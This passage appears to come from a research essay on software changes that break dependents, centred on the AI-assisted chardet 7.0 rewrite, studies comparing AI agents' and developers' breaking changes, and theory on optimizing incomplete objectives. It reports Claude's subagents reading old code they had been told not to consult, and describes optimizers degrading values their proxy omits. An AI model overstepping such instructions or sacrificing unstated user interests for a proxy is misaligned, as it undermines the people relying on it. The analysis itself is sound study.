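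He wrote thirteen requirements on his phone and had Claude, Anthropic's language model, carry them out as a programming agent. The list began with "Public API compatibility" and also asked for high accuracy on test data, speed, low memory use and frequent benchmarks. It ruled out code under the old licence. Speed and accuracy on the test files were thus the proxy objective, and the API was the contract.

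The rewrite took five days. Claude wrote the code, while Blanchard directed the design and reviewed the results. The new version has about 4,000 lines of Python and passes text through twelve stages, which choose an encoding or narrow the candidates.

In chardet's *Changelog* (2026), Blanchard announced version 7.0.0, dated 2 March, as a "drop-in replacement" for versions 5 and 6. It was 41 times as fast as 6.0.0 and correctly identified the encoding of 96.8 percent of 2,179 test files, up 2.3 percentage points.

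The speed comparison with 6.0.0 is flattering, because that version was eight days old and unusually slow. Blanchard's figures imply that 7.0.0 was about eight times as fast as 5.2.0, which had been the current version since 2023.

Measured accuracy depends heavily on the choice of test files. On chardet's test set, version 7.0.0 scored 97 percent and a rival library, charset-normalizer, scored 89 percent. In *charset normalizer*, the rival's developers report that their library scored 97 percent and chardet 7.1 scored 89 percent on a set of more than 400 files. They also complain that the new chardet was trained partly on charset-normalizer's test files and then presented as more accurate on those same files. In late March, version 7.4.0 removed an overlap between chardet's training and test data that could have inflated the earlier scores.

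### Six weeks of repairs

piwheels' *chardet* (2026), a list of package releases, gives 4 March as the date for both 7.0.0 and 7.0.1, so the first repairs came out on the same day as the version they repaired. Seven more releases followed by 13 April. The table sorts the main faults listed in chardet's changelog, along with the breaking changes that Blanchard had declared in advance.

| What users met | Repaired | Kind |
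|---|---|---|
| Files containing git hashes detected as UTF-7 | 4 March | Plain bug |
| An import path missing | 11 March | Plain bug |
| Different names for the same encodings | 11 March | Unspecified behaviour changed |
| About half a second's delay on the first call | 11 March | Unspecified behaviour changed |
| A stray byte-order mark at the start of some texts | 7 April | Unspecified behaviour changed |
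| A crash on about 2 percent of two-byte inputs | 12 April | Plain bug |
| Older encodings included in the search by default | Intended | Declared breaking change |
| Two old settings accepted but ignored | Intended | Declared breaking change |

The crash is the easiest case to classify, because no reasonable contract lets `detect()` fail on the bytes F9 92. One stage found that such bytes fitted an East Asian encoding, the next gave no candidate a score, and the program was left with an empty list. At the new speed, a test could have tried all 65,536 two-byte inputs in a few minutes.

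The git hashes are closer to the borderline. UTF-7 is an old encoding that uses only ASCII characters and writes most foreign letters as a plus sign followed by letters and digits. A Python project's requirements file, which lists the libraries it needs, can pin a library to an exact version by its git hash, which has 40 hexadecimal digits. After a plus sign, those digits look like UTF-7 for exactly fifteen 16-bit units. According to NewReleases' *pypi chardet 7.0.1*, a copy of the release notes, this broke tools such as tox, which runs a project's tests. A user, Alex Rembish, reported the fault and wrote the fix.

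Any detector that looks for UTF-7 will sometimes make this mistake, because UTF-7 files contain only ASCII characters. Version 7.1.0 stopped chardet from misreading text with "++" or a plus sign before a word as UTF-7. In August, another fix did the same for tables containing "+LAY", which is valid UTF-7 for a letter of the medieval Slavic alphabet Glagolitic.

The rewrite dropped the module `chardet.universaldetector`, from which programs had been able to import the class `UniversalDetector`. This could arguably count as a declared change, because the announcement warned that the internal architecture was completely different. But the announcement also promised to preserve the public API, and Blanchard lists the missing import path among the faults in his API compatibility work.

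The sample output on chardet's PyPI page shows the change of names. One version of the page, *Universal character encoding detector*, gives `euc-jis-2004` for a piece of Japanese text and `windows-1252` for a French one. After the repair, the samples read `EUC-JP` and `Windows-1252`. Python ignores capitalization when it looks up an encoding, so the difference would not affect a program that only decodes the French text, but a program that compares the name with a fixed string could fail. Version 7.1.0 went back to the names of version 5 by default, but the new table of names was incomplete, and chardet returned the wrong spelling for eight encodings until August.

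The first call was slow because the library had to go through 21 million numbers in its statistical models. This delay would barely affect a service that checks thousands of files, but it would slow down every run of a command-line tool that checks one file and exits. Version 6.0.0 took about 0.09 seconds per file on average, so the new version, though faster overall, may have been slower for such a tool, depending on how long version 6.0.0 took to start. Version 7.1.0 cut the first call to about 0.075 seconds.

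### The byte-order mark

UTF-16 is an encoding that uses two bytes for most characters. The two bytes can come in either order, so many files begin with a byte-order mark, a special character that lets a program work out which order the file uses. For a file in the little-endian order, Python offers two decoders:

```python
data = b"\xff\xfeH\x00i\x00"    # a byte-order mark, then "Hi"
data.decode("utf-16")           # 'Hi'
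data.decode("utf-16-le")        # '\ufeffHi'
```

The `utf-16` decoder uses the byte order mark to find the byte order and then drops the mark. The `utf-16-le` decoder assumes little-endian order, so it keeps the mark as part of the text. The extra character is usually invisible, but if the text is a table whose first column is called "name", a program that looks up "name" may not find it, because the column's name now starts with the mark.

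`utf-16` and `utf-16-le` both describe the file correctly, and `utf-16-le` is more precise. But a program that passes chardet's answer directly to `decode()` needs `utf-16`. In version 3.0.0, released in April 2017, the contributor Sebastian Noack had made chardet leave the byte order out of its answer whenever a file has a byte order mark. The rewrite brought back the more precise names. Version 7.4.1 restored the 2017 behaviour on 7 April 2026, nearly five weeks after the rewrite came out.

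Nothing that carried over to the rewrite would have preserved Noack's adjustment. The API requires only that `detect()` return a name, and both names qualify. The accuracy test was little help because, until version 7.3.0, it treated the two byte orders of UTF-16 as interchangeable, although decoding with the wrong one produces gibberish. Version 7.1.0 still had the fault, even though its tests ran every line of the new code. Even the changelog published with 7.0.0 omits the adjustment from its 2017 entry, though later editions include it.

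The old source code contained the adjustment, but Blanchard had told Claude not to look at that code. On 27 February, two days after Claude had finished the detection engine, some of its subagents (helpers it starts for smaller tasks) read one of the main old files anyway to look up how some old settings worked. That file included the rules for byte-order marks, but the new code kept its own rules for them.

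A programmer who revises old code has to remove each accommodation of this kind deliberately, but a rewrite from a list of requirements loses any that nobody thinks to list. The ban on reading the old code made such a loss more likely, though it also strengthened Blanchard's case for a new licence. He had maintained chardet when 3.0.0 came out, but his memory of the old code didn't help him catch the change when he reviewed the rewrite.

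Claude could have found the difference without reading any old code, by running both versions on the same files and comparing the encoding names they returned. It did run old versions to compare speed and accuracy. But the new version was supposed to give different answers wherever the old one was wrong, so somebody would have had to separate the unwanted differences from the improvements. Version 7.4.2 instead added tests that decode text in all 86 encodings chardet looks for. According to the changelog, these tests would have caught the byte-order mark fault before release.

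### Who was harmed

The best-documented dependent is DataProfiler, a data analysis library from the bank Capital One. In *fix*, a proposed change to DataProfiler, JGSweets (2026) began looking into the library's failures on 4 March. Chardet now labelled files as Windows-1252 that it used to label as UTF-8. JGSweets could have changed DataProfiler's tests to accept this but thought that was a poor solution, and on 13 March proposed staying below version 7, partly because of the licence dispute. The extra work was an externality that fell on DataProfiler's developers.

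The release notes do not record how many tox users' projects failed. A fix was available the same day. The notes for later versions list faults reported by other users, including chardet misidentifying Russian log files as central European text. None of these sources quantifies the damage.

They probably miss some of it, because a stray invisible character can stay in a database for a long time before anybody traces it to chardet. At 130 million downloads a month, chardet was downloaded about 145 million times while its latest version had the byte-order mark fault. Far fewer people were affected, since automated systems download it repeatedly, many projects pin older versions, and most files aren't in UTF-16.

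Blanchard had considered a new package name but kept the old one so that users would get the improvements automatically, which meant they also got the faults automatically. Unlike Cloudflare's users, a project could protect itself by specifying a version below 7, but only if its developers knew they had a reason to. A new major version number conventionally warns of incompatible changes, but the phrase "drop-in replacement" suggests that upgrading is safe. Developers also had little time to test the new version in advance because, according to piwheels, the last release candidate came out only two days before the final release.

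### Releases since April

Blanchard released three more versions in August and another in October. Version 7.5.0 dealt with text that ends in the middle of a character. chardet had correctly identified a 184-byte sample of Chinese text, but identified it as Arabic when the last byte was missing. The same error could occur with complete files, because chardet examines only part of a long file and may cut a character in half.

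Version 7.6.0 followed on 14 August. NewReleases' *pypi chardet 7.6.0* describes a new guarantee that `detect()` never returns an encoding that cannot decode the complete input. The guarantee added part of what users need to the contract, and it soon constrained an optimization. To speed up work on very large files, Blanchard and Claude changed chardet to stop ruling out encodings after the first 256 kilobytes, which let through some that could not decode the rest. Chardet's changelog lists both the speed-up and a repair as unreleased changes. The repair decodes the whole input with the winning encoding before returning that encoding.

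Blanchard is handling the next big change to the encoding names differently, by giving dependent projects months to prepare. From version 8.0, chardet will by default report plain ASCII text as Windows-1252, which includes all of ASCII. He announced this in March and added a setting that lets programs choose either behaviour.

The October release is faster and more accurate than the first version of the rewrite. Blanchard (2026), in *chardet 7.7.0*, reports that the release is 99.7 percent accurate on 3,138 files, compared with 84.4 percent for 6.0.0, and runs 359 times as fast as 6.0.0.

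### The licence

The LGPL lets anyone use a library but requires modified versions to stay under the same licence. Chardet 7.0.0 came out under the MIT licence, which has no such requirement. Meeker's *The Chardet Controversy* reports that two days after the release, someone identifying himself as Mark Pilgrim, chardet's original author, opened a complaint titled "No right to relicense this project". *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes his argument that the rewrite still fell under the LGPL because the maintainers knew the old code well, and that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights.

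Blanchard concedes that Claude's training data included chardet and that the process was not a true clean-room rewrite, in which the people writing the new code have never seen the old. He argues that the rewrite should be judged by its result. A plagiarism detector found at most 1.3 percent similarity between any part of the new version and 6.0.0, and the overlaps were things like import statements. Willison (2026) quotes Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, who saw no basis for concluding that 7.0.0 had to use that licence. Corbet points out that a translation into another programming language would also score low on similarity, yet most people would consider it derived from the original.

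On 24 March, Blanchard switched chardet to 0BSD, a licence that doesn't require users to credit him. He says this avoids the question of whether anyone can hold copyright in AI-generated code. No court has ruled on a rewrite like this one. Fedora's package listing for *python3-chardet* still shows version 6.0.0 for Fedora 45, with no explanation.

### What keeping the old behaviour would have cost

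Chardet could have become faster without causing most of the harm. Later versions restored the old names, the import path and the treatment of byte-order marks, and the library kept getting faster. The loss from sparing these dependents, Δ, must therefore have been close to zero. As with Cloudflare's record order, a preference for the old output would have helped only if somebody had known which outputs mattered.

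DataProfiler may be an exception. A detector can't become more accurate without changing some of its answers, and some dependents will have tests that expect the old ones. JGSweets doesn't say which encoding was right for the files, so it is unclear whether the old answers DataProfiler relied on were correct.

On the available evidence, the rewrite probably left most users better off. People who process many files saved time, and people with files in unusual encodings got more accurate guesses. Most of the known faults were fixed within six weeks, many of them by Claude. A slower release could have kept nearly all of these benefits and given projects that depend on chardet a chance to find the faults first.

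The case provides little evidence about how an AI system would behave with more freedom, because Blanchard chose the objectives, kept the old code off limits, reviewed the work and decided when to release it. Nobody has written a version of chardet by hand from the same thirteen requirements for comparison, and a human programmer working from them could easily have lost the 2017 adjustment too. Finding out whether AI agents break dependents more often than people do requires counts across many projects.

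## How often changes break dependents, for human developers and AI agents

The incidents in the previous sections became known because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how often changes break dependents. Researchers have measured this across large collections of open-source libraries, though mostly for changes that break the contract. More recently, they have compared AI agents with human developers.

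### Broken interfaces in Java, Go and JavaScript

Most of these studies use version numbers to tell which breaking changes a library's developers announced. Under semantic versioning, a release number has three parts, as in 2.4.1. Developers raise the first part (a major release) to warn that the release may break existing programs. If they raise only the second, for new features, or the third, for bug fixes, they are promising that it won't.

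Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues (2022) checked how well libraries keep this promise on Maven Central, the main public collection of Java libraries, in *Breaking Bad?* (unrelated to the compiler study of nearly the same name). They compared the compiled code of successive releases, looking for 31 kinds of interface change, such as removing a function that other programs can call. They then searched 293,817 client programs for uses of the changed code. Of 119,879 upgrades, 83.4 percent followed semantic versioning, but 20.1 percent of the non-major releases contained a breaking change. That share had fallen from 67.7 percent in 2005 to 16.0 percent in 2018. Only 7.9 percent of clients were affected, because most of the changes were to code that no client used.

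An earlier study of Maven Central, which used a detection tool whose development stopped in 2005, concluded that breaking changes were widespread and significantly harmed clients. Ochoa and colleagues also filtered out packages that nobody uses as libraries, which made up 88 percent of their collection. Such estimates evidently depend a good deal on what researchers count.

A similar study of the Go language, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023), found breaking changes in 28.6 percent of non-major upgrades. Client programs used only 3.1 percent of the items that changed, yet 33.3 percent of client programs used at least one of them and might have to adapt, because a few changes affected items that many programs use. Clients used 594 of the constants whose values changed, and these changes affected 18,788 versions of client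 programs. Removing a function was the most common breaking change, but the 829 removed functions that clients used affected only 2,329 versions.

The 33 percent figure for Go is much higher than the 7.9 percent for Java, but it covers only clients of libraries whose next non-major upgrade contained a break. Li and colleagues found that 50,485 of these 151,589 client versions used something that changed. Their whole dataset contains 532,832 client versions, so the share of all client versions is at most 9.5 percent.

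Both studies estimate who would be affected by upgrading, not who upgraded and had a problem. *I depended on you and you broke me* (2023), a study of the JavaScript package collection npm, instead looked for breaks that showed up when dependents built their software. It found that non-major releases of a dependency broke about 12 percent of dependent packages at some point. In half of the cases, the dependents' own developers dealt with the problem, most often by switching to another version of the dependency.

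Libraries that developers never chose can also break their programs. *Breaking-Good* (2024) examines 243 updates that broke Java programs and traces 38 of the failures to indirect dependencies, which are libraries that the updated library relies on.

### Changes in behaviour

A behavioural breaking change alters what code does when it runs but leaves names and types the same, so a tool that compares interfaces can't detect it. The changes to memcpy, `std::sort` and Cloudflare's DNS replies were all of this kind.

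*Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 97 studies of breaking changes. Of the 1,519 breaking changes in npm that one study sorted by type, 1,034 (68.1 percent) were behavioural. Yet of the 21 papers in the review that deal with the nature of breaking changes, 18 examine interface changes and only 9 examine behavioural ones. Researchers have concentrated on interface changes mostly because they are easier to find. A program can list every function that disappeared between two releases, while finding a change in behaviour requires running the code or reading it closely.

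The review also gives a breakdown of 296 behavioural incompatibilities in Java libraries. In 162 of them a function returned something different, in 105 it raised errors differently, and in the remaining 29 it changed stored data or had a different side effect.

Some behavioural breaks are not contract-correct. The machine-learning library scikit-learn changed a default setting in one of its classifiers, which raised accuracy from 0.05 to 0.82 in one example. Defaults are normally documented, so this changed the contract itself, apparently for the better. The review doesn't classify breaks by whether the contract allowed them, so the 68.1 percent doesn't measure the share of harm that came from contract-correct changes.

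Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke Me?*, describe what such a break looks like to a dependent. A chat-bot plugin for choosing a coffee shop used the JavaScript library lodash to pick three random venues from a list. In a later version of lodash, the function ignored the number three and returned a single venue. JavaScript doesn't object to an extra argument, so the plugin still ran, but it stored an empty list of candidates and failed six tests. None of the failing tests mentioned lodash in its error messages. (The upgrade was from version 3 to version 4, so semantic versioning allowed the change.)

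They also cite an earlier finding that library developers documented only 27.7 percent of the behavioural incompatibilities detected in a set of Java libraries. In bug reports from the same study, 18 percent of the resulting bugs in client programs were never fixed, although most developers had tried.

AI agents have trouble with these repairs too. *Who Broke Me?* tested whether two low-priced models could repair 100 behavioural breaks in real Python and JavaScript projects, given only the project and its error message. Qwen3-coder succeeded in 49.7 percent of attempts and GLM-4.5-Air in 60.0 percent. In about two thirds of the failures, the agent never identified the library function that had changed. Reading every change was impractical because the two library versions typically differed by more than 100,000 lines.

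### Why behavioural breaks are undercounted

A behavioural break shows up only if a dependent runs the affected code and something checks the result. Researchers usually rely on the dependent's own test suite for that check, but developers mainly test their own logic. Tests of a library's behaviour are relatively rare, according to *BreakGuard* (2026), which proposes generating them automatically, and *Update from Hell* (2026) warns that existing test suites may miss faults introduced by an update. For example, if an upgrade harms 10 percent of dependents and a quarter of those have a test that would detect the harm, a researcher who runs all the tests will report a rate of 2.5 percent.

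The Java incompatibilities suggest that the breaks a typical test suite is most likely to miss cause many of the bugs that people report. Chen and colleagues' review reports that 105 of the 296 incompatibilities, or 36 percent, could be detected only by a test with a fairly elaborate check. These caused 60 of the 112 related bugs that people reported, or 54 percent.

Some harm would escape almost any test suite. Few programmers would think to test for an invisible character at the start of a text, which chardet's rewrite produced, or to test whether running time depends on a secret key.

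Counting failed tests can also exaggerate the harm, because some tests reject new output that is just as good as the old. Some of Google's golden tests did this. Nobody has measured how much the two errors cancel out.

### Pull requests by agents and by people

Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, made the most direct comparison of agents and people so far. They started with 7,191 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) by AI agents and 1,402 by people, all in Python projects with at least 100 stars on GitHub. The agents were OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. They kept only the pull requests for five kinds of task and examined 60,324 patches from them, each containing the changes to one source file. They used a detector to search the patches for 17 patterns that can break dependents, such as removing a function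 or changing its parameters. Two of the researchers checked 94 of the detector's findings by hand and agreed with about 95 percent of them.

The table gives the share of patches with at least one potential breaking change:

| Kind of task | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
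| Chores, such as routine upkeep | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All five | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Overall, agents broke interfaces less than half as often as people, but about one and a half times as often when refactoring and more than four times as often when improving performance. These two tasks are the closest to what a contract-bounded optimizer does.

The overall rate for people mostly reflects work on new features. The rates for the other four tasks are so much lower that the average can reach 7.40 percent only if at least 86 percent of the human patches came from feature work. That leaves at most about 5,200 human patches for the other four tasks, and performance work may account for only a small part of them. Human pull requests also contained about 36 patches each, compared with 5 for agents, so one large, careful pull request could noticeably lower the human rate for performance. The agents' higher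 rate may be real, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

The tasks also weren't randomly assigned, because developers choose what to hand to an agent. They may well make intentional interface changes themselves, which would help explain why the human rate is so high for new features. Some projects may also delegate their messier cleanup work to agents, which would raise the agents' rate for chores.

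For studying contract-correct harm, the detector's main limitation is that it looks only at signatures, the names, parameters and types through which other programs use the code. It catches changes such as the removal of a public function, which usually violates the contract. A detector like this would have missed nearly everything in the earlier incidents except the import path that went missing from chardet. It also doesn't check whether anyone uses the changed function, and in Go hardly anyone did. Ferdous and colleagues therefore measure how often agents and people make this kind of change, which is only loosely related to how often they harm someone.

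*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) instead compared how often accepted pull requests introduced bugs, using 2,275 by agents and 2,275 by people. Agents introduced bugs about as often as people or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The bug count includes behavioural faults, which the signature detector misses. But it would include a contract-correct change that breaks somebody else's program only if the project later treated the change as a bug, which Fedora declined to do with the memcpy change.

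Both comparisons draw on pull requests from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently.

### Agents that optimize code

Benchmarks test agents on optimization more directly than pull requests do, because every agent gets the same tasks. *SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 102 improvements that experts made to the speed or memory use of three Python data libraries, pandas, scikit-learn and xarray. An agent receives the library as it was before the improvement and a description of what to speed up. Its patch counts as correct if it passes all of the library's unit tests for the relevant function.

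The results for the three models tested as agents were:

| Model | Correct patches | Measurable change in running time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.3% | 14.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 94.1% | 17.6% |

The experts' own patches made a measurable improvement to running time in 93.1 percent of the tasks.

A typical task has ten unit tests for a function in a library of almost 200,000 lines. If an agent's faster version returned rows in a different order, it would still pass unless one of those ten tests checked the order. The benchmark includes no programs that use pandas, so nobody knows how the correct patches would have affected such programs. Most of the patches would probably have had no effect, since they barely changed the running time. Models that come closer to the experts' performance would have more opportunities to do harm.

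Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?*, used a much stricter test of correctness. They took 19 small optimizations that developers had added to LLVM and asked agents to write each one without seeing the developers' solution. They ran each modified compiler on up to 1,000 short programs. The verifier Alive2 checked whether the compiled version refined the original, in the sense described in the first section, and a second tool estimated whether it had become slower. A result counted as valid if it passed both checks.

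The developers' patches gave valid results for 98.4 percent of the programs, and those written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini did so for 97.0 to 98.5 percent. The failures differed in severity, however. All but one of the developers' 288 failures were slowdowns, and none was a wrong answer. Sonnet's patches also caused no wrong answers, but those of the other three models did, on four to seven of the 19 tasks. Of the four models, only Gemini 3 Flash improved as large a share of the programs as the developers did.

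LLVM's own tests were unreliable for evaluating these patches. One optimization involved adding eight copies of the same one-bit number. The sum is always 0 in one-bit arithmetic, and the compilers with the agents' patches correctly replaced the calculation with 0. The existing test required a longer calculation that counts bits, so it rejected the better result, much like a golden test at Google. Xu and colleagues proposed a correction, which LLVM has accepted. The tests also missed cases in which an agent's patch made programs slower than the developers' patch did.

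Because it uses Alive2 to check patches, this benchmark comes closest to testing an optimizer against its contract alone. Like CompCert's original proof, it wouldn't catch a patch that exposed a secret key.

### Agents that keep changing the same code

A change may also cause harm later, when somebody builds on it. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took 100 stretches of development, averaging 233 days and 71 commits (saved changes), from 68 Python projects. Agents were given the code from the start of each stretch and had up to 20 rounds to make it pass the tests from the end. In each round, one agent read the failing tests and wrote up to five requirements, and a second agent changed the code to meet them.

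The researchers tested 20 models from eight providers and recorded every regression, meaning a test that passed before a change and failed after it. Most models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression. Only two, both Claude Opus models, completed more than half without one. Newer models always scored higher overall than older ones from the same provider.

These numbers are hard to compare with human performance. Nobody counted the regressions that the original developers caused over the same 71 commits. The agents were also instructed not to run the tests, whereas a human maintainer would normally run them after every change.

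On another benchmark, *SWE-Milestone* (2026), twelve leading models scored above 80 percent on isolated tasks but only 38 percent when each task built on their earlier work.

In the most recent of these studies, *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), Pan, Zhang and colleagues found out where that kind of loss comes from. They assembled 100 sequences of three tasks, each a real change to a Python project. An agent did the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the code it had written itself for the earlier tasks. Everything else stayed the same, so a difference in success should come from the starting code. They ran five agent systems with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, producing 1,996 pairs of runs.

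Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code. The gap grew to 14.0 points when the tests for earlier tasks also had to pass. In 68 percent of the pairs, the agent's own code was already failing some of those earlier tests, and only 1.9 percent of the attempts that started from such code ended with every test passing. The disadvantage disappeared where the agent's code passed the earlier tests. Excluding tasks that were already solved, agents in this group did 2.7 points better with their own code than with the developers' (95 percent confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1).

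So agents seem able to build on agent-written code that passes its tests as well as they can build on human code. This is reassuring about the project itself, but it doesn't show how other projects are affected, because the tests again check only for what the project's own developers wanted.

The 68 percent also shouldn't be read as a comparison with people. Pan and colleagues discarded every sequence in which the developers' code failed an earlier test, and many of the agents' failures were tasks they had never completed rather than working code they later broke.

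### Whether agents do worse, and how to find out

The evidence doesn't show that agents generally break dependents more often than people do. Agents introduced bugs at about the same rate as people, and they broke interfaces less often when adding features or fixing bugs. They broke interfaces more often when refactoring or improving performance. That is a reason for concern about AI optimizers in particular, but the finding comes from one study with few human patches for comparison. None of the studies measured harm from contract-correct changes, whether by agents or by people.

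A study that did would have to compare agents and people on the same changes. Pan and colleagues' paired design is a good model, and the study could proceed like this:

1. Researchers choose libraries with good documentation and many open-source dependents. They collect changes in which developers made the code faster or tidier, recent enough that the models haven't seen them in training. Agents get the same code and the same task.
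2. Reviewers who don't know who wrote which version discard any version that violates the documentation. The library's own tests can help, but the reviewers have to ignore tests that check unspecified behaviour. Otherwise they would throw out the very changes that the study is about.
3. The researchers find dependents that use the changed code and run their tests with the old version, the developers' version and the agents' version. They use the dependents as they were before the change, because later versions may have adapted to the developers' solution. Running each test several times identifies those that fail at random.
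4. They also record what the changed code returns to each dependent and how long it takes, which can reveal differences that no test checks. *Who Broke Me?* uses a similar comparison of returned values to help agents find the cause of a break.
5. The reviewers decide which differences would harm a user and which only upset a brittle test.

Because of Hyrum's law, the useful measure is the share of dependents that a change harms, not whether it harms any.

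A fair comparison must also measure how much harm agents and people do for the same gain in speed. An agent that leaves the code mostly unchanged will harm almost nobody, and agents in SWE-Opt usually left it that way.

The researchers could repeat the agents' runs, this time instructing them to keep the old behaviour wherever possible, including behaviour the documentation doesn't promise. If the agents' code turned out just as fast, Δ (the performance given up to spare dependents) would be close to zero for most changes, and the harm in the first runs would have been avoidable. If the code turned out slower, the difference would give a rough estimate of Δ across many libraries. So far, researchers have had to guess Δ from one incident at a time.

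## What theory predicts when an objective leaves things out

Russell argued informally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that if a system optimizes many variables and its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. He compared this to King Midas, who got what he asked for rather than what he wanted. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns the idea into a theorem, whose assumptions fit some software changes much better than others.

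### The model and its first theorem

In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every attribute. Each attribute also has a lower limit. The person can change the world only through a robot, and gives it a proxy objective that includes only J of the attributes, where J < L. The person knows that the robot will improve the proxy, but not how. The model also assumes complete optimization, meaning the robot eventually raises the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

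Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply this to a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of these four can total at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, since well-being is extremely hard to measure. As the algorithm optimizes the proxy, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it started. The same happens when the proxy includes any other pair of attributes.

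Their Theorem 1 states that if the robot's changes settle on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower limit in that state. To prove this, suppose one of these attributes were still above its limit. Since every attribute uses resources, the robot could lower this one slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

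Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state may still be better than the initial one if the missing attributes matter little.

### Speed and durability

The following illustration, with invented numbers, uses the same kind of constraint. A program has a speed s and a durability d, which could stand for how well it protects data in a crash. Neither can be negative, s² + d² can be at most 100, and users value the program at s + d. It starts at (6, 8), and an optimizer then improves speed alone:

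| Speed | Durability | Value | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 14 | start |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 | highest possible value |
| 8 | 6 | 14 | no better than the start |
| 8.66 | 5 | 13.66 | end, if a contract requires d ≥ 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | end, without a contract |

Value rises at first because the program had too much durability for its speed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the extra value per unit of resources used on an attribute its sensitivity. Here it is 1/(2s) for speed and 1/(2d) for durability. These start at 1/12 and 1/16, so users gain when resources move from durability to speed. The two sensitivities are equal when speed reaches 7.07. After that, users lose more from the drop in durability than they gain from the added speed. Raising speed from 9.9 to 10 lowers durability by 1.41.

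In the model, a contract clause requiring d ≥ 5 raises durability's lower limit from 0 to 5 and cuts the users' loss from 4 to 0.34. But Theorem 1 still applies, so the optimizer lowers durability to exactly 5. The courier's van in the first section similarly used up most of the time the contract allowed. To ensure that users end up no worse off than they began, the clause would have to require a durability of at least 6. Someone would also have to think of including durability in the contract.

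### When the loss has no limit

Users in this example can lose at most 4, because durability can't fall below zero. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the loss can exceed any amount. First, for every level of value, the set of possible states worth at least that much is compact, which here means bounded. Loosely, a state pushed too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one missing attribute has a low enough lower limit. If both conditions hold, completely optimizing any incomplete proxy makes the person worse off, by an amount that depends on how far the missing attribute can fall.

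The first condition fails if the rate of exchange never gets worse. Suppose gaining a unit of speed always requires giving up one unit of durability, and users value the two equally. The optimizer could then keep trading durability for speed forever without changing the total value to users.

For most libraries the loss does have a limit, because the worst a program can do to its users is fail completely, and they can usually go back to the old version. But reverting doesn't help someone whose cryptographic key has already leaked, or whose database has been filling with invisible characters for a month.

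### How well the assumptions fit software

The theorem fits best where improving the objective requires reducing an attribute it omits, as when ext4 gained speed by keeping data in memory longer before writing it to disk. It also fits compilers that remove the code that erases a cryptographic key from memory, since skipping that write saves time. Compiler developers have looked for such savings for decades, so compilers come about as close to complete optimization as any software does.

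The order of records in Cloudflare's replies does not fit the model well. The model assumes that people want more of every attribute and that every attribute uses resources, but one cannot have more of an order. Compatibility with existing programs could be the attribute instead, but preserving it would have taken almost no resources. Giving it up therefore freed almost no resources for saving memory, and the proof of Theorem 1 no longer works.

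The harm came from the change itself. If 1.1.1.1 had always put aliases last, programmers would have written software that could read them there, and nobody would have been worse off. In the model, value depends only on the current state of the world, so the model can't represent this kind of harm unless the state includes what people had come to expect. Impact penalties suit this kind of harm better because they measure change from a baseline.

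Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do deal with needless harm elsewhere in their paper, where the person can switch the robot off or give it a new proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case, the robot sacrifices much of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny improvement in the proxy. The person's only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. To get a more useful result, they assume that the robot is efficient, which roughly means that it changes no attribute more than its gain in the proxy requires. If the proxy then consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivities, small enough steps always leave the person better off.

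Cloudflare's change was not efficient in this sense, because moving the aliases gained almost nothing. A contract-bounded optimizer has no reason to be efficient either. The guarantee also requires the person to know the current sensitivities and update the proxy before they change much, which maintainers can't do if they don't know who depends on their software.

A single patch falls far short of complete optimization, and most programs can improve in one respect before they have to lose something in another. A program at (4, 5) in the illustration uses only 41 of its 100 units of resources, so its speed could rise from 4 to 8.66 without any loss of durability. AI agents may usually be in this situation now, since most of their patches on the SWE-Opt benchmark did not measurably change running time. But optimizers work on code that earlier optimizers have already improved, so the room for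 improvement without loss shrinks. Clang, for example, broke more constant-time code as it improved.

### Counting everything with the wrong weights

Putting everything that matters into the objective may not be enough, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They study proxies that increase with every attribute people care about but give those attributes different relative weights than people do. In their example, an AI system that runs a restaurant has an objective that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it may still end up serving as many meals as possible to customers who hate them.

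Their theorem concerns the frontier, the states in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. Some proxy of this kind lowers value to a given level if and only if some state on the frontier has a value that low. In the speed example, maximizing 10s + d leads to about (9.95, 1.00). Users value that at 10.95, hardly better than if the optimizer had ignored durability. LLVM adopted the new `std::sort` based on a weighted average of this kind, which counted ordered data but gave it much less weight than some tests on random data.

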